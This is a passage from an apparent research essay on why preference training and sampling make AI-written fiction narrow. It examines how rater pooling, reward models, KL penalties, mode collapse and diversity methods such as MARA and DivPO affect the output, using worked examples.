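Some studies of machine-written fiction report much higher agreement. For *A Confederacy of Models* (Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams, 2023), 12 chat models and five people wrote about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel by John Kennedy Toole. Two raters scored each of the 65 stories on ten criteria. Their weighted κ, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48, and their total scores correlated at 0.58.

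One reason is that the stories differed widely in quality. The average score was 80 out of 100 for GPT-4 and 32 for Alpaca, a small early model, so raters with very different tastes could still agree about many of the stories. If we treat 0.58 as $r_{\text{between}}$, halve the spread of $s_j$, and leave personal taste and error unchanged, the correlation falls to 0.26. With a quarter of the spread, it falls to 0.08, about the same as the agreement among the seven students. Low agreement can therefore mean that the stories are nearly equal in quality, even if nobody's taste is especially strong.

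Training also affects how much raters agree. The raters in Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams were creative writing students with experience of the marking scale, and they scored qualities such as grammar, plot logic and fidelity to Toole's style. Someone can give a story high marks for all of these without wanting to read another like it. A common rubric makes raters judge the same qualities, which hides some of the personal taste they would show if they chose freely. It doesn't guarantee agreement, though, since the seven students disagreed even though they also received training and written definitions.

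Some published figures are for averaged ratings, which can be reliable even when individual readers agree only weakly. In the study that introduced the psychological depth scale, the reliability of ratings averaged over readers was 0.60, compared with about 0.27 for five-reader averages among the seven students. If the 0.60 also refers to five readers, it corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.23 between individuals. The gap between reliability and individual agreement is wider in larger groups. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports a reliability of 0.976 for average ratings of the beauty of photographs, but an average correlation of just 0.40 between individual viewers. A reward model can therefore learn a highly reliable average that many readers don't share.

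Developers often collect preferences by asking raters to compare two answers to one prompt from the same model. Those answers are probably closer in quality than a GPT-4 story and an Alpaca story, so agreement on them is likely closer to the seven students' level than to 0.48. Ignoring personal taste may still do little harm for such pairs, because κ and α measure how much of the variation is shared but not how much readers care about the difference.

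### What a middling average can hide

Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, measured how much readers disagreed about each of 12 stories by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each of 115 readers rated the creativity of one story from 1 to 7, first on impression and again after answering 11 detailed questions. Readers disagreed less about stories with higher average ratings. The correlation between the mean and standard deviation of a story's ratings was −0.71 for the first ratings and −0.74 for the second. Readers nearly agreed on stories averaging above 5.5 and were more divided on those averaging between 3.5 and 5.5. The researchers conclude that an average rating around 4.5 often reflects polarized readers rather than a mediocre story.

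Part of the pattern comes from the scale. If the average is 6 out of 7, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 2.2, whereas an average of 4 allows up to 3. Because each person read only one story, the spread also includes differences in how generously people rate, which have nothing to do with taste. With eight to eleven readers per story, it is hard to tell two opposed camps from a wide scatter of opinion. Readers could also remember their first rating when they gave the second, and the questions in between encouraged them to reconsider, so the second rating isn't a clean repeat of the first.

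A test of the pooling explanation would still need individual ratings as well as averages. These 12 stories are unsuitable for such a test because Sathya and colleagues instructed Gemini to exaggerate one quality in each story, such as strangeness or emotional depth, at the expense of others. An ordinary request for a story contains no such instruction.

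## What has happened when only the pooling rule was changed?

The most direct way to study pooling is to keep the same judgments and change only how they are combined. Chung and colleagues came close when they trained personal and collective models on readers' choices between literary passages, but they compared the models' predictions, not stories written to score highly on each model. Other researchers have varied the pooling rule more systematically, using chatbot answers and summaries.

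### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate an uncensored chat model's answers to prompts about gender. Raters used five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. The instructions defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on a group. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they were not unanimous on roughly 85% of them.

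The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into preference pairs in five ways and used DPO to train seven small open models on each version. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows what each rule does with an answer that two people rate 1 and a third rates 5, and how far toxicity fell on average compared with the original models.

| Rule | Labels from ratings of 1, 1 and 5 | Fall in toxicity |
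|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average and round | 2 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | 1 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus | none, since the rule drops the answer | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues describe keeping every rating as preserving disagreement, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But keeping every rating is still pooling, because the model isn't told who gave each one. The experiment compares several kinds of pooling and doesn't include a version without pooling.

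The rules also leave different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while full consensus leaves only about 260 answers, and this smaller dataset alone may explain full consensus's poor result. Comparing averaging with majority vote is fairer because each gives one label per answer. Averaging reduced toxicity by 45% more than majority vote did.

Averaging may have done better than majority vote because it takes account of a minority's objection, which a majority vote ignores. It may also just be more precise. Three people using a five-point scale can easily give three different ratings, and under majority vote one of those is then picked at random. That would explain why majority vote did barely better than a single random rater.

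If the minority's objection is what matters, the rules that removed the most toxicity could also remove the most of whatever a few readers dislike in fiction. Suppose one reader in three finds a horror story repellent and the other two enjoy it. A majority vote would record no objection, but an average would lower the story's rating. This extrapolates from insults to horror stories, and in the four-story example even a majority vote favours the gentle tale.

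In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained some models on women's toxicity ratings and others on men's. The models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. The difference was 0.035, about a seventh of the reduction from training on everyone's ratings. But agreement within each sex was only moderate (a Krippendorff's α of 0.38), so most of the disagreement remained inside the groups. A test with fiction would need to group readers by how they rank stories.

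### Confident scores for contested texts

The pooling rule could also affect how a reward model treats texts that divide readers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of paired chatbot answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which three to five people had judged each pair. By their definition, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. They attribute most of the disagreements to differences in preference, such as how long an answer should be, rather than to mistakes. Aesthetic taste played a part in 14% of the contested MultiPref pairs they examined and 22% of those from HelpSteer2. One such pair was two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky".

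One Bradley-Terry reward model was trained on the majority's choice for each pair, and another on every individual choice. In theory, the model trained on every choice should score a text that two-thirds of readers prefer slightly above its rival, and a text that everybody prefers far above its rival. If so, the gap in scores would usually be smaller for a random contested pair than for a random pair on which raters agreed. It was smaller only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance, across both training rules and both collections.

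Training on every rater's choice instead of the majority choice mostly made the reward model less confident, whether or not raters agreed. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority choices. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 0.58 and 0.66. The two models matched individual raters' choices about equally often, 65% and 66% of the time.

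A reward model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to HelpSteer2's combined ratings partly reflected disagreement among raters. It gave the better-scoring answer an average lead of 1.57 points when raters agreed, 1.22 when they disagreed and 0.86 when they saw a tie. The lead for contested pairs was still slightly closer to the lead for agreed pairs than to the lead for ties.

In the four-story example, such a reward model might give the gentle tale about as large a lead as it would give a story that everyone preferred. Later training would then push the chat model towards gentle tales as hard as if everyone preferred them. But if horror readers were a large enough majority, the same overconfidence would help the horror story, because it strengthens whichever preference pooling has produced, mild or bold.

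Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict both raters' average judgment and how much their judgments will vary. Their main version identified contested pairs better than chance and was as accurate as the ordinary models. They suggest that developers could use such models to find contested examples and remove them or treat them specially. Removing them could make AI fiction blander, because if the pooling explanation is right, stories that divide readers are what it lacks. Some developers may already be training on data filtered this way, since the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement.

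An older experiment gives some idea of what a reward model learns when it is trained only on comparisons that raters agreed on. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) used human judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters had split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and voted 22 to 0 on another. The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a balanced range and a random sample. The high-agreement set was therefore as large as the others, whereas the full-consensus rule in the toxicity experiment left less training data.

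The reward model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate, and the one trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate. Gooding and Mansoor then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The scores of the model trained on high-agreement comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratings for factual consistency, 0.35 with those for coherence and 0.51 with those for relevance. For the model trained on the balanced range, the correlations were 0.35 for factual consistency, 0.54 for coherence and 0.74 for relevance.

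They argue that raters agree most when one text is plainly worse than the other, so models learn superficial lessons from unanimous comparisons. A reward model trained only on unanimous choices between stories might likewise learn to penalize obvious faults but have little basis for choosing between two competent stories. The poor result for the low-agreement set suggests that not all disagreement is valuable, since many of those comparisons may have been too close to call.

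### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also replace the single score with several. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains a small set of reward models so that the share of them preferring a text matches the share of raters who preferred it. It fits the first model to the raters' vote shares and each later model to the errors that remain. The method does not use the raters' identities.

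They measure error by squaring the difference between the predicted and actual shares of raters who prefer an answer. If 60% prefer one answer, a single reward model whose vote counts as 100% for that answer has an error of 0.16. On four datasets of chatbot answers and summaries, sets of two to four reward models had a lower average error than the best possible all-or-nothing model. That is an easy standard to beat, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60% instead of 100%. But it does so by giving that answer a higher score, so a chat model trained to maximise the score will still favour it.

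If each of the three taste groups in the four-story example had its own reward model, each model would rank a different bold story first. Together, the models would still reproduce the vote shares if they broke ties at random.

But a very different population would produce the same vote shares. Suppose two-thirds of readers like the gentle tale best, one-third like it least, and both groups divide evenly over the order of the bold stories. The gentle tale again beats each bold story two-thirds of the time, and the bold stories again tie with one another. A developer who fits a set of reward models to these shares could end up with several that score the gentle tale highest, even if no reader likes it best. The researchers acknowledge that vote shares cannot identify the underlying mix of preferences. To find the horror readers, a developer would need to know which judgments came from the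 same person.

The researchers also checked whether the reward models in each set had distinct preferences. They used a model to generate 100 answers to each of 50 prompts, then ranked the answers with every reward model. The rankings differed, though less for summaries than for the other datasets. The paper also includes the answers that five of the reward models ranked highest for a few hand-picked prompts. Their top answers to whether the Bible is based on facts varied in length and emphasis, but all were cautious and neutral. The first and fifth reward models had the same top answer to which sport is hardest.

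These examples suggest that changing the reward model has a limited effect when it is used only to select among existing candidates. A reward model fitted to horror readers cannot pick a horror story if none of the 100 candidates is one. Training a separate chat model on each reward model might have a larger effect. The paper recommends using several such models for creative work, including story writing, but its experiments did not include fiction.

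### Pooled votes for twists and dark humour

Some evidence from fiction also suggests that pooling need not favour mild writing. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to prompts and other users vote for the ones they like, so the vote totals are another form of pooling.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used these stories to build nearly 44,000 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs. Each story had at least ten votes, and the vote totals in each pair differed by a clear margin. The winner was always the story posted later, so it did not lead because it had more time to collect votes. The researchers also balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often than shorter ones.

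They then read 50 pairs. Many of the winning stories had an unexpected twist, clever wordplay or surprising humour. In one, a tyrant queen overcomes her opponents with absurd politeness. Another, about a woman and a captor called Decimator, has dark themes and humour that borders on the obscene. Many of the losing stories seemed dry or confusing. The reading was informal, and Fein and colleagues do not count how often winners and losers had each feature. Still, these winners are hard to reconcile with the idea that pooled judgments always reward inoffensiveness.

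The voters may have more similar tastes than a developer's raters do. Forum users choose which prompts to open and which stories to finish, whereas paid raters usually judge whatever pair comes next. Someone who dislikes horror can ignore a horror prompt and leave the voting to people who enjoy it. The voters on a given prompt may therefore have nearly the same taste, in which case pooling their votes would lose little of what each of them prefers. This explanation is plausible, but Fein and colleagues did not test it. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

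Voting for stories can also produce a different winner from comparing them in pairs. Suppose three equal groups of readers give the earlier ratings of 9 for their favourite, 6 for the gentle tale and 2 for the other bold stories, and vote only for stories they rate at least 8. Each bold story then gets votes from a third of the readers, and the gentle tale gets none. The same readers would put the gentle tale first if they compared stories in pairs. Reddit also allows downvotes, which could hurt a divisive story, but only if the readers who dislike it open it and vote.

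Fein and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on Reddit votes could predict the choices of paid readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote new stories for 40 of the prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each. The 46 crowdworkers who compared them chose the reward model's favourite 57% of the time and the other story 41% of the time. The reward model had matched Reddit voters' choices in 78% of the test pairs. The lower figure could mean that crowdworkers and Reddit voters have different tastes, but the stories also changed, from human writing to machine writing that the reward model had never trained on. It would be easier to separate these two explanations if crowdworkers judged the original Reddit pairs.

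## Would training and sampling narrow the output even if all readers agreed?

When three equal taste groups judge the four stories, the gentle tale scores ln 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than each bold story. People who use a chat model see only what it writes after further training. That training can turn the same lead into a mild preference for gentle tales or make the model write almost nothing else.

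### From a lead in score to a share of the output

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the chat model answers a prompt with text $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the probability that the reference model does. RLHF searches for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average score of the model's answers. The second is the KL divergence between the two models, and β sets how heavily training penalises it. To find the best $\pi$, define

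$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The remaining sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. It is never negative and equals 0 only when the two are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Ideal training multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

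Suppose the reference model writes each of the four stories 25% of the time. The bold stories score 0, so their multiplier is 1. The gentle tale's multiplier is $e^{\ln 2/\beta}=2^{1/\beta}$. At β = 1, this multiplier is 2, and the gentle tale's share rises to 2/5, or 40%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1,024, and the share rises to 1,024/1,027, or 99.7%.

Suppose instead that all readers have the same taste. Each chooses the horror story over any other in two out of three comparisons and splits evenly between the rest. The horror story then leads by ln 2, and its share is 40% at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 0.1. The output is exactly as concentrated as in the first case, and only the winner differs. A developer who saw one story make up 99.7% of the output could not tell from that share whether readers had disagreed.

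Agreement can even make the output narrower. If the like-minded readers chose the horror story 19 times out of 20, its lead would be ln 19, about 2.9, and its share would be 86% at β = 1. With two equal taste groups, the gentle tale and the two bold stories tie, so training leaves their shares unchanged at any β. Some kinds of disagreement therefore preserve diversity.

A small β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. If estimation error gives two equally good gentle tales scores that differ by 0.2 points, the higher-scoring one becomes $e^2$ (about seven) times as likely as the other at β = 0.1. The output can therefore narrow towards the highest-scoring kind of story and also narrow within that kind.

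### What common settings aim for

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that low diversity is often the correct solution to the problem that developers set. They compare two texts at a time, which removes $Z$ from the formula:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

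If the two texts start out equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their scores. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a lead of 0.1 points makes one text about $10^{43}$ times likelier than the other. This figure depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A value of β from one project therefore means little in another unless their reward models use similar scales.

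Reducing β helps a rare story only if it scores higher than the common one. Suppose that the reference model writes the gentle tale ten times as often as the horror story. If both get the same score, the ratio stays at ten to one whatever β is. For the trained model to write both equally often, the horror story must score β ln 10 higher, which is 2.3 points at β = 1 and 0.23 at β = 0.1.

In one of their simulations, the text with the lower score (0.75, against 1) started out almost seven times as likely as the other. The formula predicts that the two should be equally common when β is about 0.13, and the trained model did switch from mostly producing the lower-scoring text at β = 0.15 to mostly producing the higher-scoring one at β = 0.10.

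### Narrowing without any readers

Some experiments remove readers' tastes. GX-Chen and colleagues told Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. They rewarded it with 1 for either number in the right format and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with various values of β and random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers. Usually it was 1, which the model was already more likely to pick before training.

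That is narrower than the formula predicts, since two answers with equal scores should keep their original ratio. A probable reason is that training comes to favor one of them by chance. Only the KL penalty then pulls the model back toward the original ratio, and an answer that the model has stopped giving can't earn any reward.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test, a little closer to fiction, in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, invent people with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. They rewarded the model only for following the required computer format, then counted the different names, birthplaces and occupations in 10,000 attempts.

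Before training, 30% of the names in valid answers were distinct. After DPO on answers the model generated during training, only 12% were. Part of the drop is because the original model got the format right less than half the time, so its list of names was shorter and had fewer repeats. But the paper's percentages imply that the number of distinct names also fell, from about 1,390 in 4,550 valid answers to 1,160 in nearly 10,000, and that the number of distinct cities fell from about 630 to 320. DPO on a fixed set of answers raised the number of distinct names to about 2,280, so the narrowing seems to come from training repeatedly on the model's own latest answers.

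The third case comes from Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked models to choose at random with stated odds, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split, and measured the gap between the requested odds and the actual answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo-2, an open model with published versions from every training stage, the average gap was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.411 after DPO. It rose slightly further, to 0.442, after a last round of reinforcement learning that used automatic checks for correct answers as the reward, so readers' tastes played no part in that increase.

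All three experiments use short answers with no literary merit to judge. They show that training can narrow a model's output even without disagreement among readers, but they don't measure how much of the sameness in fiction has this cause.

### Does a KL penalty prevent collapse?

Some researchers describe the KL penalty as a safeguard against this narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that training with the penalty has a single best solution, in which every possible output keeps some probability, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning.

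Both are right about the mathematics. Without the penalty, a model gets the highest average score by always writing the top-scoring text. With it, $e^{r/\beta}$ is always greater than 0, so no text that the reference model could write disappears completely. But the remaining probability can be so small that almost any reader would say the model had collapsed. At β = 0.1, each bold story keeps a share of about one in a thousand, and someone who asks for ten stories has a 3% chance of seeing one that isn't the gentle tale.

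A developer could keep more variety by raising β, but Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the chat model then stays close to the reference model, whose output people like less. At β = 10, the gentle tale's share rises only from 25% to 26%. That keeps the bold stories, but it would equally keep the clumsy and incoherent ones that preference training is supposed to remove.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the output, so that common outputs are rewarded less. The aim is for the model to write each text with a probability proportional to its reward. This would suit rewards with a natural zero, such as points in a game, better than scores learned from comparisons. If the gentle tale scored 0.69 and the others 0, the model would write only the gentle tale. Adding 1 to every score would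 reduce the tale's share to 36%, even though it wouldn't change any prediction about readers' choices.

### Turning the penalty round

The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over texts that the trained model writes. The model can therefore stop writing horror stories with little penalty, because texts it never writes hardly affect the average. Forward KL averages over the reference model's texts instead, and heavily penalises the trained model for abandoning any of them, so many researchers have expected it to preserve variety.

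GX-Chen and colleagues show that the switch is no cure. With forward KL, the optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where Λ is a number larger than the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Texts with equal scores still keep their original ratio. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest score, and the text with that score takes up nearly all the probability. For the four stories, with equal starting shares and a lead of ln 2, the two formulas give these shares for the winner:

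| β | Winner's share, reverse KL | Winner's share, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 90% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The direction of the KL penalty makes some difference. At β = 0.1, one story in ten still comes from the losers under forward KL, compared with about one in 350 under reverse KL. This may be why other researchers report benefits from forward KL. Lanchantin and colleagues cite a comparison of several penalties in DPO, in which forward KL gave the most diverse answers and reverse KL the most accurate. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also argues that developers have neglected alternatives to reverse KL, though it deals with tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics. But at the weak settings that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, both penalties lead to a narrow model.

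### Giving good but rare texts a bonus

If the target is too narrow, a developer can choose another. GX-Chen and colleagues do this with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They set a score threshold for good answers and use as the anchor the good answer that the reference model is most likely to write. Every other good answer receives the anchor's score, plus a bonus of β times the log of how many times rarer it is than the anchor under the reference model.

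Suppose the reference model writes the gentle tale 70% of the time and each of three bold stories 10%, and all four pass the threshold. Each bold story gets the gentle tale's score plus β ln 7, which is only 0.19 points at β = 0.1. This bonus offsets the bold stories' lower starting probability, so the model ends up writing each of the four 25% of the time. When the task was to choose 1 or 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give both answers about equally often.

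The gain was smaller on open-ended requests. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' prompts and had it answer a separate set of creative questions ten times each. The ten answers contained 4.01 distinct ideas on average before training, 3.88 after one standard method, and 4.14 and 4.62 after the two versions of MARA. With standard errors of about 0.25, only 4.62 looks like a real improvement. MARA did not restore the average distance between embeddings, which fell from 0.220 to 0.192 with the standard method and to 0.186 and 0.193 with the two versions of MARA. Quality did not appear to suffer, since a second reward model that was not used in training scored both versions above the standard method.

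For fiction, MARA's effect depends heavily on the score threshold. Where scores have no natural cut-off, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest taking the top few of each batch. If pooling readers' tastes has given gentle tales the highest scores, perhaps only those tales will qualify, and MARA will spread the probability evenly among them. The stories would then differ in plot but all end happily. MARA addresses low diversity but doesn't correct a reward model's bias toward inoffensive stories.

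### Training on unusual winners

Two other methods change which preferences the model learns from. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested one of them on stories from r/WritingPrompts. It paired stories for the same prompt and treated the one with more votes as the winner. Ordinary DPO gives each pair equal weight. The paper's diversified version gives a pair more weight the further the winner's embedding is from those of the other stories for that prompt, so a popular story with an unusual plot or style counts for more. The most typical story for a prompt gets a weight of 0.

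The researchers trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with β = 0.1, and generated four stories for each of 1,000 new prompts. They measured quality with a reward model trained on Reddit votes. The best diversified model, based on Llama, scored almost as high as GPT-4o, and its plots were nearly as varied as the human writers'. Chat models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored well for quality but had low diversity.

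One prompt was a line of dialogue, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone who doubts himself after a promotion or around the time of his coronation, and in three his wife or lover reassures him. The diversified model wrote about a president who cannot bring himself to take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a family that hunts sea spirits and a young bear who becomes king. The summaries of the storm and sea-spirit stories show little connection with the prompt, so some of the variety may have come from not following the prompt.

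Five of the researchers also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each side won. In the rest, the judges could not decide or did not reach a majority.

| Diversified model against | Better best story | More diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

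The judges nearly always agreed about diversity when the comparison was with GPT-4o (Krippendorff's α of 0.95), but barely agreed when it was with ordinary DPO (0.12). The difference in quality from ordinary DPO was not statistically significant, so the weighting seems to have done little harm to quality. Its benefit to diversity, though, is harder to see against ordinary DPO than against GPT-4o.

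Ordinary DPO had already produced most of the gain in variety. Its stories were more varied than GPT-4o's, even when the researchers asked GPT-4o for something very different from its earlier attempts. In one of its stories for the prompt about the king, he murders his wife because of a prophecy. Yet this model was trained on pooled votes, with a β at which the four-story calculation predicts that the winning story would have a 99.7% share.

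The calculation assumes perfect training, whereas Chung and colleagues made three passes through a fixed set of human stories and adjusted the model through a relatively small set of added weights. They suggest that the variety of those stories helped keep the output varied. Readers' votes are also noisy, which keeps the margins between stories small. So neither pooled judgments nor β = 0.1 is enough to make a model's fiction narrow or mild, and the texts it learns from also matter.

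With the weighting, quality dropped when each prompt had at most four stories, probably because a large fraction of the pairs had a weight of 0. Setting a minimum weight or using better stories restored the quality but lost part of the gain in diversity.

Lanchantin and colleagues' method, DivPO, uses a chat model's own answers instead of human stories. A reward model scores a batch of answers to one prompt. DivPO then picks the most unusual of the answers scoring near the top as the winner, and the most typical of those scoring near the bottom as the loser. Ordinary DPO trains on the pair, again with β = 0.1. The setting ρ limits how far a score may be from the top or bottom, as a percentage of the range of scores. A larger ρ allows more variety but also lower-scoring winners.

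Their best-known result is a gain of 74.6% in diversity over ordinary DPO with a loss of 6.4% in quality, at ρ = 30%. The outputs were lists of five keywords for a story with a given title, however, and diversity meant the number of different words in 16 lists. When an untrained copy of the model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories, the benefit was much smaller:

| Source of the keywords | Different words in 16 stories | Reward model's score |
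|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 766 | 0.161 |
| Ordinary DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At ρ = 30%, the stories used 15% more distinct words than those from ordinary DPO and scored 2% lower. At ρ = 50%, they used 30% more and scored 7% lower. A wider vocabulary doesn't guarantee different plots, and one model wrote all the final stories, which probably made them more alike than their keywords were.

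*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* measures the emotional arcs of stories and the ways they open, which word counts and embedding distances can miss. Both became less varied even in models whose training was supposed to preserve diversity. A model could therefore pass the usual diversity tests while its stories still open in the same few ways and follow the same emotional arc.

### Can a higher temperature bring the variety back?

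The sampling software gives users a control that needs no retraining. Temperature raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results:

$$p_T(i)=\frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

If the software could apply temperature to whole stories, raising it would reverse the effect of a small β. After training at β = 0.1, the gentle tale is 1,024 times as likely as each bold story. At T = 2 the ratio falls to 32 to 1, which still gives the gentle tale 91% of the output. T must reach 10 to bring the ratio down to 2 to 1 and the share back to 40%. With equal starting shares, the ratio depends on β and T only through their product. A model trained at β = 1 and run at T = 0.1 would therefore have the same 1,024 to 1 ratio and produce the gentle tale 99.7% of the time.

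But a low temperature can't explain the narrow output in the experiments here that report their settings. Lanchantin and colleagues, GX-Chen and colleagues (in their test with creative questions) and Jang and colleagues (in their GPT-4o tests) all sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

Real software applies temperature to one word at a time, which is why T = 10 is useless in practice. Suppose that at one point in a sentence ten words would fit, and the model gives them a combined probability of 99.9%. The other 0.1% is spread evenly over 50,000 words that make no sense there. At T = 1, one word in a thousand is nonsense. Each unsuitable word is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that their combined share grows quickly as the temperature rises. By the formula, they make up 15% of choices at T = 1.5, 69% at T = 2 and 99.9% at T = 10. The text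 therefore becomes incoherent at a much lower temperature than horror stories need to regain their share. It also gets worse as it continues, because the model has to build on the nonsense it has already written.

Software can limit the damage by removing the least likely words before it draws one. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely words, stopping once their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95%. In the example, that would remove all 50,000 unsuitable words, and a high temperature could then safely vary the wording. But it could also remove the bold stories. If the first word decides which story follows, and the gentle tale's opening word has a probability of 99.7%, top-p sampling discards the other openings before temperature has any effect.

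Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it chose A every time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of its answers. On some of their tasks, the model's top answer was more than a million times as likely as the next, a gap of over 14 in log probability. Turning that gap into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's software allows at most 2. Even the smallest gap they report, 3.75, would require a temperature above 4.

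These figures probably overstate the problem for fiction, because a choice between A and B depends on one word, whereas a story gives the software hundreds of chances to depart from the most likely word. The evidence from more open-ended tasks is still discouraging. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised the temperature to get more varied names, cities and occupations, quality dropped sharply. In the keyword task, DivPO gave more diversity at any given level of quality than the original model did at the several temperatures they tried. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites earlier work in which a higher temperature added more incoherence than novelty.

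The model may still contain the variety that temperature fails to recover. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the requested odds in a single reply, instead of making one choice per reply, its average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. A user might similarly ask for a list of very different plots and pick one at random. But when Chung and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for something different, its complete stories were less varied than those of a small model trained on human stories.

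## Do readers share a preference for familiar, long and polished text?

If all readers share a bias, a reward model would learn it from a single reader, without pooling the choices of many. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the choices of one horror reader who, between two equally frightening stories, tends to pick the one that resembles stories she already knows. The reward model will score a story about a haunted house above an equally frightening one about a haunted swimming pool, and a chat model trained with it will mostly write about haunted houses.

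Separate reward models for each taste group would therefore bring back horror, satire and monologue, but within each genre the most familiar kind of story would still score highest. If ratings consist of shared taste, personal taste and error, a common liking for the familiar is part of the shared taste, so relying on agreement among readers would not remove it either.

### A bonus for what the base model already writes

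Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this liking, which they call typicality bias, is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. They draw on findings in psychology that people come to like what they meet often, judge easily processed text to be truer and better, and accept what fits their expectations with less thought. As a measure of familiarity they use the probability that a base model gives to a text, since base models learn which sequences of words are common. They assume that the score for a text $y$ is

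$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the text's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. With this score, the optimum of training under a KL penalty becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

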